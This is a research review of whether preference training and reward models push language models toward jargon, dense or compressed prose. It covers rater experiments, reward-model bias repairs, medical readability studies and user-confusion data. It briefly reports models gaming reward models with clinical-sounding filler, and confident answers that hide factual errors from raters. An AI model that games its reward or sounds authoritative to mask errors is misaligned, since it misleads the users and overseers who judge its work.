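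Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers. One of the abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

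| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100, so training that covers the added material may matter more than general experience reading research. But Eriksson didn't measure mathematical skill, and he acknowledges that the fields may differ in other ways. The equation also implied that the researchers had built a model, and a reader who believed this had some reason to think better of their work. An expert in the paper's own subject would be better placed to see that the model had nothing to do with the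 work.

### Readers who prefer plain words

Other studies find that difficult writing makes readers think less of the writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had the longer words. In another experiment, readers thought the writer of a dissertation abstract was more intelligent when they read a simplified version. Synonyms from a thesaurus often fit a sentence badly, which may explain part of the first result. Long general words also differ from jargon, because a reader who knows them can see that a shorter word would have done.

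Jargon itself can put readers off. In 2020, the communication researcher Hillary Shulman and colleagues had people read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, with or without jargon. Those who read the jargon reported less interest in science and felt less qualified to discuss it, even when the text defined the terms. A user who reacts this way might rate an answer poorly without finding anything wrong with its content.

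In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments, each with about 200 people, who read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. Experts wrote the summaries in the first experiment, and language models generated them in the other two. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest version. Those who knew more reported similar experiences with all three.

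This is close to the opposite of the rater preference claim, since the least informed readers had the most to gain from plain language. Better-informed readers also had a reason to want more complexity. The simplest summaries in the first two experiments left out details, and knowledgeable readers skipped more sections of simple summaries in all three experiments. They most often skipped the section on the limitations of the research.

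August and colleagues measured whether a summary was easy and engaging to read, while Weisberg and Eriksson asked people to judge the quality of an explanation or of research. Someone could enjoy the plain version more and still think the technical one was better. The texts also differed. A summary of a real paper reports findings, so a reader has less need to assume that an unfamiliar term contains the missing part of an explanation.

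### Ratings of model answers

Lay people sometimes prefer a model's harder-to-read answers to an expert's easier ones. For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected answers from ChatGPT and from lawyers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Lay people then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer. In the first experiment, 50 people who didn't know the sources gave the model an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 people also rated the model higher, with averages of 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people knew who had written each answer, and their ratings showed no clear difference.

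The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) but harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues measured this with Lix, a readability score that adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. The model scored 72 and the lawyers 57, where a score of 60 counts as very difficult. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred the model's answers because they mistook complexity for quality, but say their experiments can't establish the reason.

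The answers to a question about a fence differed in more than how technical they sounded. A council had rejected someone's plan for a colored metal fence and wanted a basic timber one. The model cited two planning acts and advised the person to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the legal requirements needs no planning permission, and that those requirements limit its height, not its material or color, unless special protections apply to the property. The lawyer's answer is plainer and more useful to someone who wants to build the fence, but it leaves them with conditions to check, while the model gives a firm recommendation.

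Participants may have responded to the model's confidence. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers tend to hedge, while models often sound overconfident. In the first two experiments, three of the model's 18 answers opened with a phrase such as "As a lawyer". Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and no lawyers rated them, so the experiments can't show whether legal knowledge would have reversed the preference.

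Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the confidence and complexity of model answers separately. They told five language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles. In one style, the models had to use "complex language, long words and technical terms", as if they were experts. In another, they had to use short words, as if they were talking to a child. Two more styles called for an authoritative tone and an uncertain one. Some crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, others marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

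More complex answers tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.53, but assertiveness correlated more strongly with those ratings, at 0.68. People also tended to find complex answers more assertive, so some of the apparent preference for complexity could be a preference for confidence. Some of it could also reflect better content, since a model told to write like an expert may include more information.

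Hosking and colleagues then checked a sample of the answers to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the task.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
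| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every style except the uncertain one, although their instructions told them to look facts up. An authoritative tone made this worse, but technical language did not. The gap between the two groups was 14 points for technical answers and 20 for simple ones. Hosking and colleagues checked only about 60 answers in each style, so this difference is weak evidence that technical language helps people find errors. But it doesn't support the idea that jargon makes factual errors harder for lay raters to notice.

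Crowdworkers, however, marked 3.2% of the technical answers as repetitive, while Hosking and colleagues marked 15.2%. For simple answers, the figures were 0.3% and 1.7%. A lay reader may not realize that two technical phrases mean the same thing, and so may mistake a repeated point for a new one. This resembles Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon makes an explanation seem to contain more than it does.

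Hosking and colleagues call their own labels "expert", but they study language models and don't specialize in the subjects of the answers. They probably found more errors than the crowdworkers because they checked more carefully. They also didn't compare their own preferences with the crowdworkers', so the experiment can't show whether people who know less favor technical answers more.

### Separating wording from content

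The experiments that compare readers with different knowledge are mostly not the ones that isolate wording. The table shows what each held constant.

| Experiment | What changed | Same length? | Same information? | Compared readers by knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Lombrozo, substituted jargon | Technical terms in place of plain ones | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Cruz and Lombrozo, invented jargon | Meaningless terms added | No | Yes | No |
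| Väth and colleagues | Irrelevant neuroscience added | No | No | Yes |
| Eriksson | Irrelevant equation added | No | No | Yes, by field |
| August and colleagues, third experiment | Complexity of a summary | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Whole answer, by a model or a lawyer | No | No | No |
| Hosking and colleagues | Style instruction to a model | No | No | Only for finding errors |

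Cruz and Lombrozo came closest to changing only the wording when they replaced plain phrases with jargon, although "aromatic hydrocarbons" is still more specific than "dangerous chemicals". Their invented terms avoid this problem but make the text longer. Both kinds of jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, so neither length nor real information can explain the whole effect.

The third experiment by August and colleagues gives the most direct comparison between readers. The models had to explain a paper's details in simpler language instead of dropping them, which made the plain summaries longer. Plain language still helped readers who knew little about the topic, but not other readers. This counts against the claim that raters who know less prefer technical-sounding answers when an answer has real content to convey. But the participants were describing their experience as readers,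 and a rater judging which of two answers is more accurate might still give the technical one more credit.

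## Do preference data and reward models favor jargon?

Lay readers tend to prefer plain wording when an answer has real content, but a reward model trained on people's choices won't necessarily learn this preference. In the most direct test so far, people usually rejected needless jargon, while reward models showed almost no preference either way.

### Answers rewritten to add jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how evaluators respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The jargon test used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer with specialist terms, and then rewrote that technical version in simple language for non-experts. The test compared the two rewrites because any side effects of rewriting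 should affect both.

In an example about exercise, the plain answer mentions "healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the technical one mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The jargon is heavy and the plain version is deliberately simple, so the test doesn't show how people would react to an occasional technical term.

Three crowdworkers in the United States or Britain judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. All had passed a screening test for AI tasks and had to explain each choice in writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

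They report skew, the share of pairs in which an evaluator favors the version with more jargon, and miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's.

People favored the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models did so in 47.5% on average. Miscalibration for jargon was above 50%. That sounds like a strong bias, but two evaluators with these rates would often disagree even if their choices were unrelated:

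```
0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.485
```

The first product is the chance that the reward model picks jargon and people pick plain language, and the second is the chance of the reverse. If their choices were unrelated, miscalibration would therefore be about 48.5%. The reward models didn't favor jargon overall, but they also didn't disfavor it as people did. This result is an average, so one of the four models might still favor jargon while another penalizes it.

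The human result is also less certain than it looks. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed in only about a third of the pairs that had a clear majority. Individual judges probably chose jargon more often than 20.9% of the time, because a majority vote doesn't count the choices of outvoted judges. Writing a justification may also have made the judges less tolerant of jargon, since Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon impressed people less once they had tried to explain something themselves.

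For the three general-purpose judges, Bharadwaj and colleagues report the largest departures from human choices on length and vagueness, not jargon.

### From a slight lean to a strong one

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model label jargon in 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time.

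Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 54.4% corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 points. But the natural pairs differ in more than jargon, so the 54.4% doesn't show that anyone chose an answer because of its jargon. A technical answer may also be more detailed or accurate, or the question may call for technical terms.

A reward model could still learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality. If it gave every technical answer an extra 0.18 points, the technical version would win every comparison between otherwise equal answers. A 54.4% lean in the data would then become a 100% skew, because skew depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much.

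Training on the scores can also enlarge a small lead. In the standard form of RLHF, a setting called β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If training works perfectly, the odds of writing a technical answer instead of an equally good plain one change as follows:

```
odds after training = odds before × exp(score gap / β)
```

Suppose a model starts out writing each version half the time. A gap of 0.18, with β set to 0.1, raises the odds of the technical version about sixfold, so the model writes it about 86% of the time. A smaller β would raise that share further. A slight preference among raters could therefore lead the model to write the technical version most of the time.

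However, the reward models in the experiment had not simply learned such a bonus, or their skew would have been far above 47.5%. They may have learned that jargon suits only some questions, or penalized other flaws in the rewritten answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each of the five features correlates with being preferred. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Because these averages cover all five features, they don't show how much either favors jargon in particular. The skew figures describe jargon more directly, and they show that the reward model is more tolerant of it than people are. If training against such a model produced jargon, the cause might be the reward model's failure to learn what raters dislike rather than the raters' own preferences.

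### Teaching a reward model to reject jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer, keeping the original preference. They made 750 such pairs for jargon, added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

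Across the five features, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. For jargon alone, skew fell by 25.8 points and miscalibration by 17.0 points. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the fall in jargon miscalibration runs from 2.9 to 31.1 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

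| Evaluator | Pairs in which the jargon version won |
|---|---|
| People, by majority | 20.9% |
| Reward models before the repair | 47.5% |
| Reward models after the jargon repair | 21.7% |
| Reward models after a joint repair for length, vagueness and jargon | Just over 23% |

The repaired models chose jargon about as often as people did, but not necessarily in the same pairs. Their miscalibration was still at least 33%, which is roughly what we would expect if their choices were unrelated to people's, given how often each chose jargon. A reward model that always rejected the jargon version would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs. The extra examples evidently taught the models that jargon is usually bad, but didn't teach them to recognize when people find it useful. The models might therefore also penalize technical terms that expert users want.

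Correcting the reward for one feature can also disturb another part of it. The same method slightly increased miscalibration for list formatting and flattery, although those changes were too small to distinguish from zero. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) explains that surface features in preference data correlate with real quality and with one another, so correcting for one may redirect a bias instead of removing it.

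### Words that feedback training may favor

Heavy jargon is easy for raters to notice and reject, but they may respond differently to words that only make a text sound a little more academic. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such words by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B with a version whose post-training included a method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model.

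Juzek and Ward gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical and biological abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. They then counted how often each word appeared in the roughly two million words each version produced. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The words that increased also included some that were there by chance, such as "radar", which a few of the original abstracts discussed.

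The comparison can't show that human choices caused the increases, because the two models differ in other training as well. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating procedure. They had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. They scored each version by how many of the favored words it contained, giving more weight to the words that had increased most. After removing versions with notorious AI words such as "delve", they chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores.

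The 400 participants came from countries where English is an official or widely used language, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Technology companies often hire raters in such countries. The participants were 30 years old on average, and each was asked to judge 20 of the pairs. Almost half were excluded because they failed attention checks, answered too fast or finished too few items, which left 4,039 ratings.

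Participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time, a lead of about 0.1 points in Bradley-Terry terms. Juzek and Ward report this preference as statistically significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated many pairs and each pair received more than 100 ratings. Their second analysis accounts for this and gives the same estimate with more uncertainty. Its published figures imply a 95% interval from about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split, so the experiment is weak evidence that raters prefer these words.

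Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

Most of the words are formal rather than specialist, so the experiment concerns academic style more than jargon. The paired abstracts were also written separately from the same keywords, so they could differ in other ways. Juzek and Ward consider several reasons why raters might favor such words, including age, regional varieties of English, and a tendency to treat certain words as a sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text. The jargon hypothesis depends on the last of these, but the experiment didn't compare participants who knew medicine with participants who didn't.

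### Newer tests of reward models

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide evidence that the training data can determine whether a reward model favors long words. Starting from the same small Llama model, they trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, leaving out different raters each time. They tested how well the models predicted the omitted raters' choices, then estimated which features of the answers were associated with better predictions.

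On PRISM, the reward models were more accurate when the rater had chosen the answer with more syllables per word, while on Community Alignment they were more accurate when the rater had chosen the one with fewer (estimated effects of +0.33 and −0.32). A reward model that has learned to reward long words will be right more often when people choose them, so these estimates suggest that the PRISM models learned to favor longer words and the Community Alignment models shorter ones.

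A difference between the datasets might explain this. PRISM's opening answers come from 21 language models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that its reward models relied heavily on which model had written an answer. Long words may have helped identify the models that people liked. They couldn't do so in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers. Syllables are also a crude measure of jargon, and on PRISM the number of different words in an answer mattered more than twice as much as syllables did.

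Other tests have found strong style biases in reward models but did not isolate technical language. Fein and colleagues studied five reward models and found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. This bias against hedging could indirectly favor expert-sounding prose, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment found complex answers more assertive. An older reward model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias. A bias toward jargon in one reward model may likewise be absent or reversed in a later one.

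In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from Chatbot Arena pairs in which people chose the answer that style would not have predicted. Five reward models agreed with people in only 20% to 51% of these deliberately difficult pairs. Liu and colleagues then changed the weights that turn a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a score, to reduce the influence of features such as length and confidence. This raised agreement by 18 points on average, to about 51%. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but someone must name the features in advance, and jargon is often left out. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, covers five features, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, but not jargon.

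*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) offers a more direct sign of technical drift. It describes training a model for conversations about matters such as sleep and mood, with penalties for bad habits added as training went on. One penalty, created at step 117, targets replies that repeat what a person just said in "denser, more clinical language" without adding anything clinical. Another targets long explanations of the nervous system before a simple suggestion. These descriptions fit the jargon hypothesis well, but they don't show how common the habits were or whether the raters behind the reward model liked them.

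### What datasets record about raters

To test whether less knowledgeable raters make preference data favor jargon, researchers need to know who made each choice. At least one large dataset, MultiPref, includes this information. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Researchers could label which answer in each pair has more jargon and check whether the crowdworkers chose that answer more often than the experts did. They would also have to account for accuracy, since experts may choose a technical answer because it is correct.

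*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that preference data reward, combines the expert and non-expert votes in MultiPref.

Other datasets record less direct signs of knowledge. PRISM includes raters' education, employment and familiarity with language models, while Community Alignment includes education. In both, the raters were also the users, judging answers in their own conversations. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, records whether raters work in or study information technology, but it has only 17 raters.

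Education can be a misleading substitute for expertise. In Community Alignment, reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of unseen raters who had no schooling beyond secondary level. This may not mean that less educated people want different answers, because nearly all of these raters came from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models were picking up differences between the rounds. They found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics that would explain the result.

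## Has training made models' writing more technical, and is human feedback the cause?

Post-training makes models write more densely and formally than their base models. Human feedback may have caused part of that change, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the rest of post-training. The compressed, jargon-heavy English that users complained about in 2026 looks like a different change, and training for short, correct answers explains it better than raters' approval does.

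### Dense prose after post-training

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with about 12,000 English texts, including podcast transcripts, news, fiction and academic articles. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. The models were GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each size with and without post-training.

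The post-trained models used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. For example, one of the Llama models wrote about reducing "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution", where a plainer writer might have mentioned cutting down fewer trees. The models also used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") two to five times as often. The Llama base models used both at rates much closer to people's. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones, so the style probably doesn't come from a lack of ability.

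These results support the claim that training makes models' writing more formal, but they show less clearly that it makes the writing more technical. Nominalizations make text harder to read because they lengthen words and can hide who did what. But the words GPT-4o overused most were literary, such as "camaraderie" and "tapestry", and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. GPT-4o also used passives with no stated agent, which are common in scientific prose, only about half as often as people did.

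Reinhart and colleagues think post-training caused the change but can't say which part of it, because companies don't publish the details. Raters may have rewarded dense prose, or the worked examples that models learn from before RLHF may already have been dense.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar style in essays that people wrote with a model's help. Compared with essays people wrote alone, these had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when models made minimal edits to a person's essay, they raised the number of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Minimal edits should leave the content mostly unchanged, so the models seem to produce this style even when the content doesn't require it.

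### Reading levels in medical answers

Medicine has the largest collection of readability scores. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026) reviews 140 studies of 21 chatbots. Most answers required a secondary-school or early college reading level, while the usual recommendation for patients is eighth grade. *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) combines 86 tests from 42 studies. Answers scored below college level in only 10 of the tests, and in none did they score as low as sixth grade, a stricter level commonly recommended in the United States.

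These scores show that the answers are hard to read, but not that training made them so. Doctors and hospitals also write above the recommended reading level. *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication* cites a study of 2,585 patient education materials from leading medical journals. Only 2.1% met the sixth-grade recommendation, and 8.2% met the eighth-grade one. A model that had only learned to imitate medical writing would therefore also write above the recommended level.

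*Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials* compares ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer surgery with existing online materials. ChatGPT's answers had a slightly lower Flesch-Kincaid grade, which indicates easier text, but also a lower Flesch Reading Ease score, which indicates harder text. Both formulas use sentence length and word length but weight them differently, so we can calculate the lengths that the two scores imply.

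| Text | Median grade | Median reading ease | Implied words per sentence | Implied syllables per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online patient materials | 10.8 | 51.2 | 19 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT | 10.0 | 42.9 | 11 | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT, asked to simplify | 5.8 | 74.3 | 12 | 1.4 |

The last two columns are rough because they treat the medians as if they came from a single text. They suggest that ChatGPT used shorter sentences but longer words than the online materials, and that it simplified its answers by changing the words. Bulleted lists may account for some of the short sentences. Whittaker and Sun note that calculators handle lists so differently that their reading-ease scores for the same text can differ by 10 points.

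Some of the long words are unavoidable. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* tested chatbots on primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. An answer that prepares a patient to discuss the disorder with a doctor can hardly avoid terms such as "hypokalemia" (low potassium). Whittaker and Sun also found that higher-quality answers were harder to read, although quality accounted for only about 6% of the variation in reading ease.

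The subject doesn't fully explain why the answers are hard to read. Whittaker and Sun asked GPT-4o six questions from earlier studies, and its answers averaged 28 for reading ease, a postgraduate level. When they asked for a sixth-grade reading level, the average rose to 75, about seventh grade. They didn't score the quality of the simplified answers. In one study they reviewed, asking for "simple terms" raised reading ease from 39 to 55 but lowered the quality score from 36 to 32, on a scale from 16 to 80.

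The scores also don't show a steady rise over time. The review of 140 studies found that GPT-4 wrote more readably than GPT-3.5. More recent models still score well above the recommended level. In *A centralized decision-making support consultation response for fertility preservation*, for example, Gemini 3.0 had a median grade of 12.6. But the studies used different questions, so they can't establish a trend. The review suggests that RLHF may add formal, cautious phrasing and disclaimers. It also names the scientific papers in the models' training data as a possible cause, but it tests neither explanation.

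### A more compressed style

Clark and colleagues provide the best evidence on recent models. They studied 14, nine of them at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models at different stages of training, two versions of Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3.

The models wrote in three settings. Twelve held casual conversations on ten topics, such as whether to rent or buy a home, with another model playing the user. The nine recent models looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 wrote persuasive essays for school assignments, which Clark and colleagues compared with 2,934 highly rated student essays.

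Clark and colleagues then applied the measures of difficult wording described earlier. In one coding conversation, Claude Opus 5 wrote four times that "every behavioral test was verified red against the original". The words are ordinary, but readers will understand the sentence only if they know that programmers call a failing test "red". It apparently means that each new test failed on the old code, as a test that detects the bug should.

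Translating the recent models' text into Japanese and back reduced the number of rare word pairs in all three settings. It usually reduced the number of nouns used as verbs and of inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. The models had therefore used this wording when a more ordinary version was available. They also tended to leave out optional words more often than the translations did, as in "the job you hate" instead of "the job that you hate". Translation reduced stacked nouns and long grammatical dependencies in conversation and coding, but mostly not in the essays.

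The comparison with people's writing supports the same conclusion, though it is less exact. All nine recent models used more rare word pairs and more of the odd inanimate subjects than people did. But the human baseline for casual conversation was film and television subtitles, and film dialogue differs from advice about renting in many ways besides who wrote it. The study also shows that models overuse features known to slow readers down, but Clark and colleagues didn't have anyone read the models' text to measure how much it slowed them.

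The small models provide the best evidence about causes. Translation had little effect on text from the two Llama models and the Olmo base model, but it changed text from Olmo Think, which reasons at length before answering, as much as text from the frontier models. Within the Olmo family, the effects were smallest for the base model, larger for Instruct, and largest for Think. All the texts went through the same translation program, so the program's tendency to use common wording can't easily explain these differences.

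Meta trained the Llama Instruct models partly on people's choices between answers. These models already had the dense, noun-heavy style in the experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, but Llama Instruct showed little of the compressed style in the study by Clark and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different measures, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that training can include feedback from raters without producing the compressed style. Olmo Think differs from Olmo Instruct in more than one part of its training, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause would ideally require studying models during training.

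Models can also become more capable without their writing becoming more compressed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap.

### Rewarding short answers

Clark and colleagues suspect that the compressed style comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow them. Models can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, which favors putting more into fewer words.

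To test whether this kind of pressure can change a model's grammar, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A program checked each sentence, and the reward was:

```
reward = (1 if correct and well formed, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens
```

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The model had no instruction to write compactly. Most of the events allowed a choice between two correct sentences, one a token shorter than the other. For example, the model could write "knew that the answer was wrong" or leave out "that".

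When β holds the model near its starting point, the ideal result of training follows the same formula as the earlier calculation for jargon:

```
odds of short version after = odds before × exp(λ × tokens saved / β)
```

With β at 0.04, a model that starts by using each version half the time should use the shorter one 56% of the time if the length penalty λ is 0.01, and 92% of the time if λ is 0.1. In the experiment, the model did shift gradually toward the shorter versions as the penalty rose. When Clark and colleagues set β to zero, removing the restraint, any length penalty led the model to choose the short version almost every time. People are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

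With neither a penalty nor a restraint, the share of short versions ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the run's random start. So in this experiment, rewarding only correctness let the style drift in no particular direction, and the length penalty set the direction.

The habit spread only a little beyond the trained constructions. The model also began to drop "that" in new places, such as "was sure the door was locked". Clark and colleagues tested four less similar choices, and only one shifted. Without the restraint, the model more often wrote "the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house". It didn't start to avoid passives or shorten "in order to", and it already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" before training.

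The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's grammar less like people's, even without a rater. But omitting "that" is very different from using unexplained jargon, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model used more technical terms. It also doesn't show that the companies behind the frontier models used such a penalty.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for the difficulty of model writing, and they predict different patterns.

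| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Raters reward expert-sounding text | Technical wording increases when training uses people's choices |
| Training rewards brevity and correct answers | Wording becomes compressed when training uses checkable tasks |
| Models learn to write for other AI agents | Wording is hardest in work that agents pass to one another |
| Models discuss harder content | The difference disappears when the content stays the same |

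Harder content explains the disease names in medical answers, and perhaps part of the link between quality and difficulty. It doesn't explain the compressed style, because round-trip translation removed much of that style while keeping the meaning roughly the same.

Rater approval remains a reasonable explanation for the dense, formal style, which post-trained models had and base models mostly lacked. However, the evidence from raters is weak. Juzek and Ward found at most a slight preference for words that post-training favors, and the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test usually rejected heavy jargon. Rater approval is also harder to accept as an explanation for the compressed style, because earlier work cited by Clark and colleagues shows that training on human feedback rewards longer answers. This argument is weaker for recent models, since Fein and colleagues found that several newer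 reward models penalize length.

The brevity explanation fits the omitted words and the growth from Olmo Instruct to Olmo Think, and a small experiment supports it. It explains technical vocabulary least well. Pressure for brevity could favor jargon, because a specialist term often saves words, but a rare technical word may use at least as many tokens as a longer familiar phrase.

Coding agents write plans, notes and instructions for other agents to read, or for the same model to read in a later session. If training rewards them only for finishing the job, they could develop a shorthand that models understand. The compressed style was weaker in single essays than in coding sessions, which fits this explanation. But it also appeared in casual conversations where the model had no tools and no other agents to work with, so the habit would have to carry over from coding to conversation. Clark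 and colleagues analyzed only the models' replies to users, so they couldn't check whether models write more obscurely for one another.

These causes can also combine. Training on code might teach a model a compressed shorthand, and a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes jargon, like those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, would not remove it. Raters' judgments would then have failed to prevent the jargon without having caused it.

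### Complaints about Claude

By 2026 users were complaining about "Claudish" and its unfamiliar terms. In a review of Claude Fable 5.1, the technology publication Every described the original Fable 5 as "slow and hard to understand". Its reviewers had similar complaints about Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. According to Every, Anthropic promised that Fable 5.1 would communicate more clearly, with less stock phrasing, shorter updates and closer attention to instructions about writing. The reviewers agreed that it did, and one said "I can actually understand what it's saying".

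On Every's writing test, Fable 5.1 wrote at a seventh-grade level, Fable 5 at an eighth-grade level and GPT-5.6 Sol at a ninth-grade level. Fable 5 scored as easier to read than Sol, although the reviewers complained about Fable 5's language and not Sol's. The test used passages for essays, so Fable 5's explanations of its work may have been harder to read. The scores also fit the earlier point that reading-level formulas miss jargon made of short words.

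Every also found that its office assistant used less than half as many tokens with Fable 5.1 as with Opus 5, for comparable results. A model can evidently use fewer tokens without writing obscure sentences, since it can take fewer steps or leave out things the user doesn't need. The verdict on clarity comes from a handful of reviewers who had early access from Anthropic and knew which model they were using. The lower scores for Opus 5.5 in Clark and colleagues' study are firmer evidence that a developer can make a model's writing plainer from one version to the next, though we can't tell from them how Anthropic did it.

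### Do users struggle more with harder text?

A higher reading level matters most if it leaves users confused. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of confusion in more than 84,000 real conversations about finance and health, contributed by US users of ChatGPT and Gemini and dating from July to October 2025. The signs were users repeating or rephrasing an earlier request, or saying that they didn't understand an answer. The researchers then tested whether the earlier answers in the conversation had been harder to read, accounting for the topic, the user's goal and other features of the text.

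Reading ease had no significant overall link with repeated requests in either subject. Unexpectedly, users were slightly more likely to ask for clarification after easier text. Each extra point of reading ease was associated with about 1% higher odds of a clarification request, so a 10-point difference would correspond to about 10% higher odds.

The relationship also depended on answer length. In finance, the model that Wang and colleagues fitted to the data predicts more misunderstanding as easy-to-read answers get longer, and less as hard-to-read answers get longer. They suggest that a long answer in simple sentences can still be demanding because the reader has to keep track of its qualifications and alternatives.

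Users' goals made more difference than the reading level to whether they asked for clarification. After accounting for the other factors, people trying to learn about finance had about 2.6 times the odds of asking, while people looking up a simple fact had lower odds.

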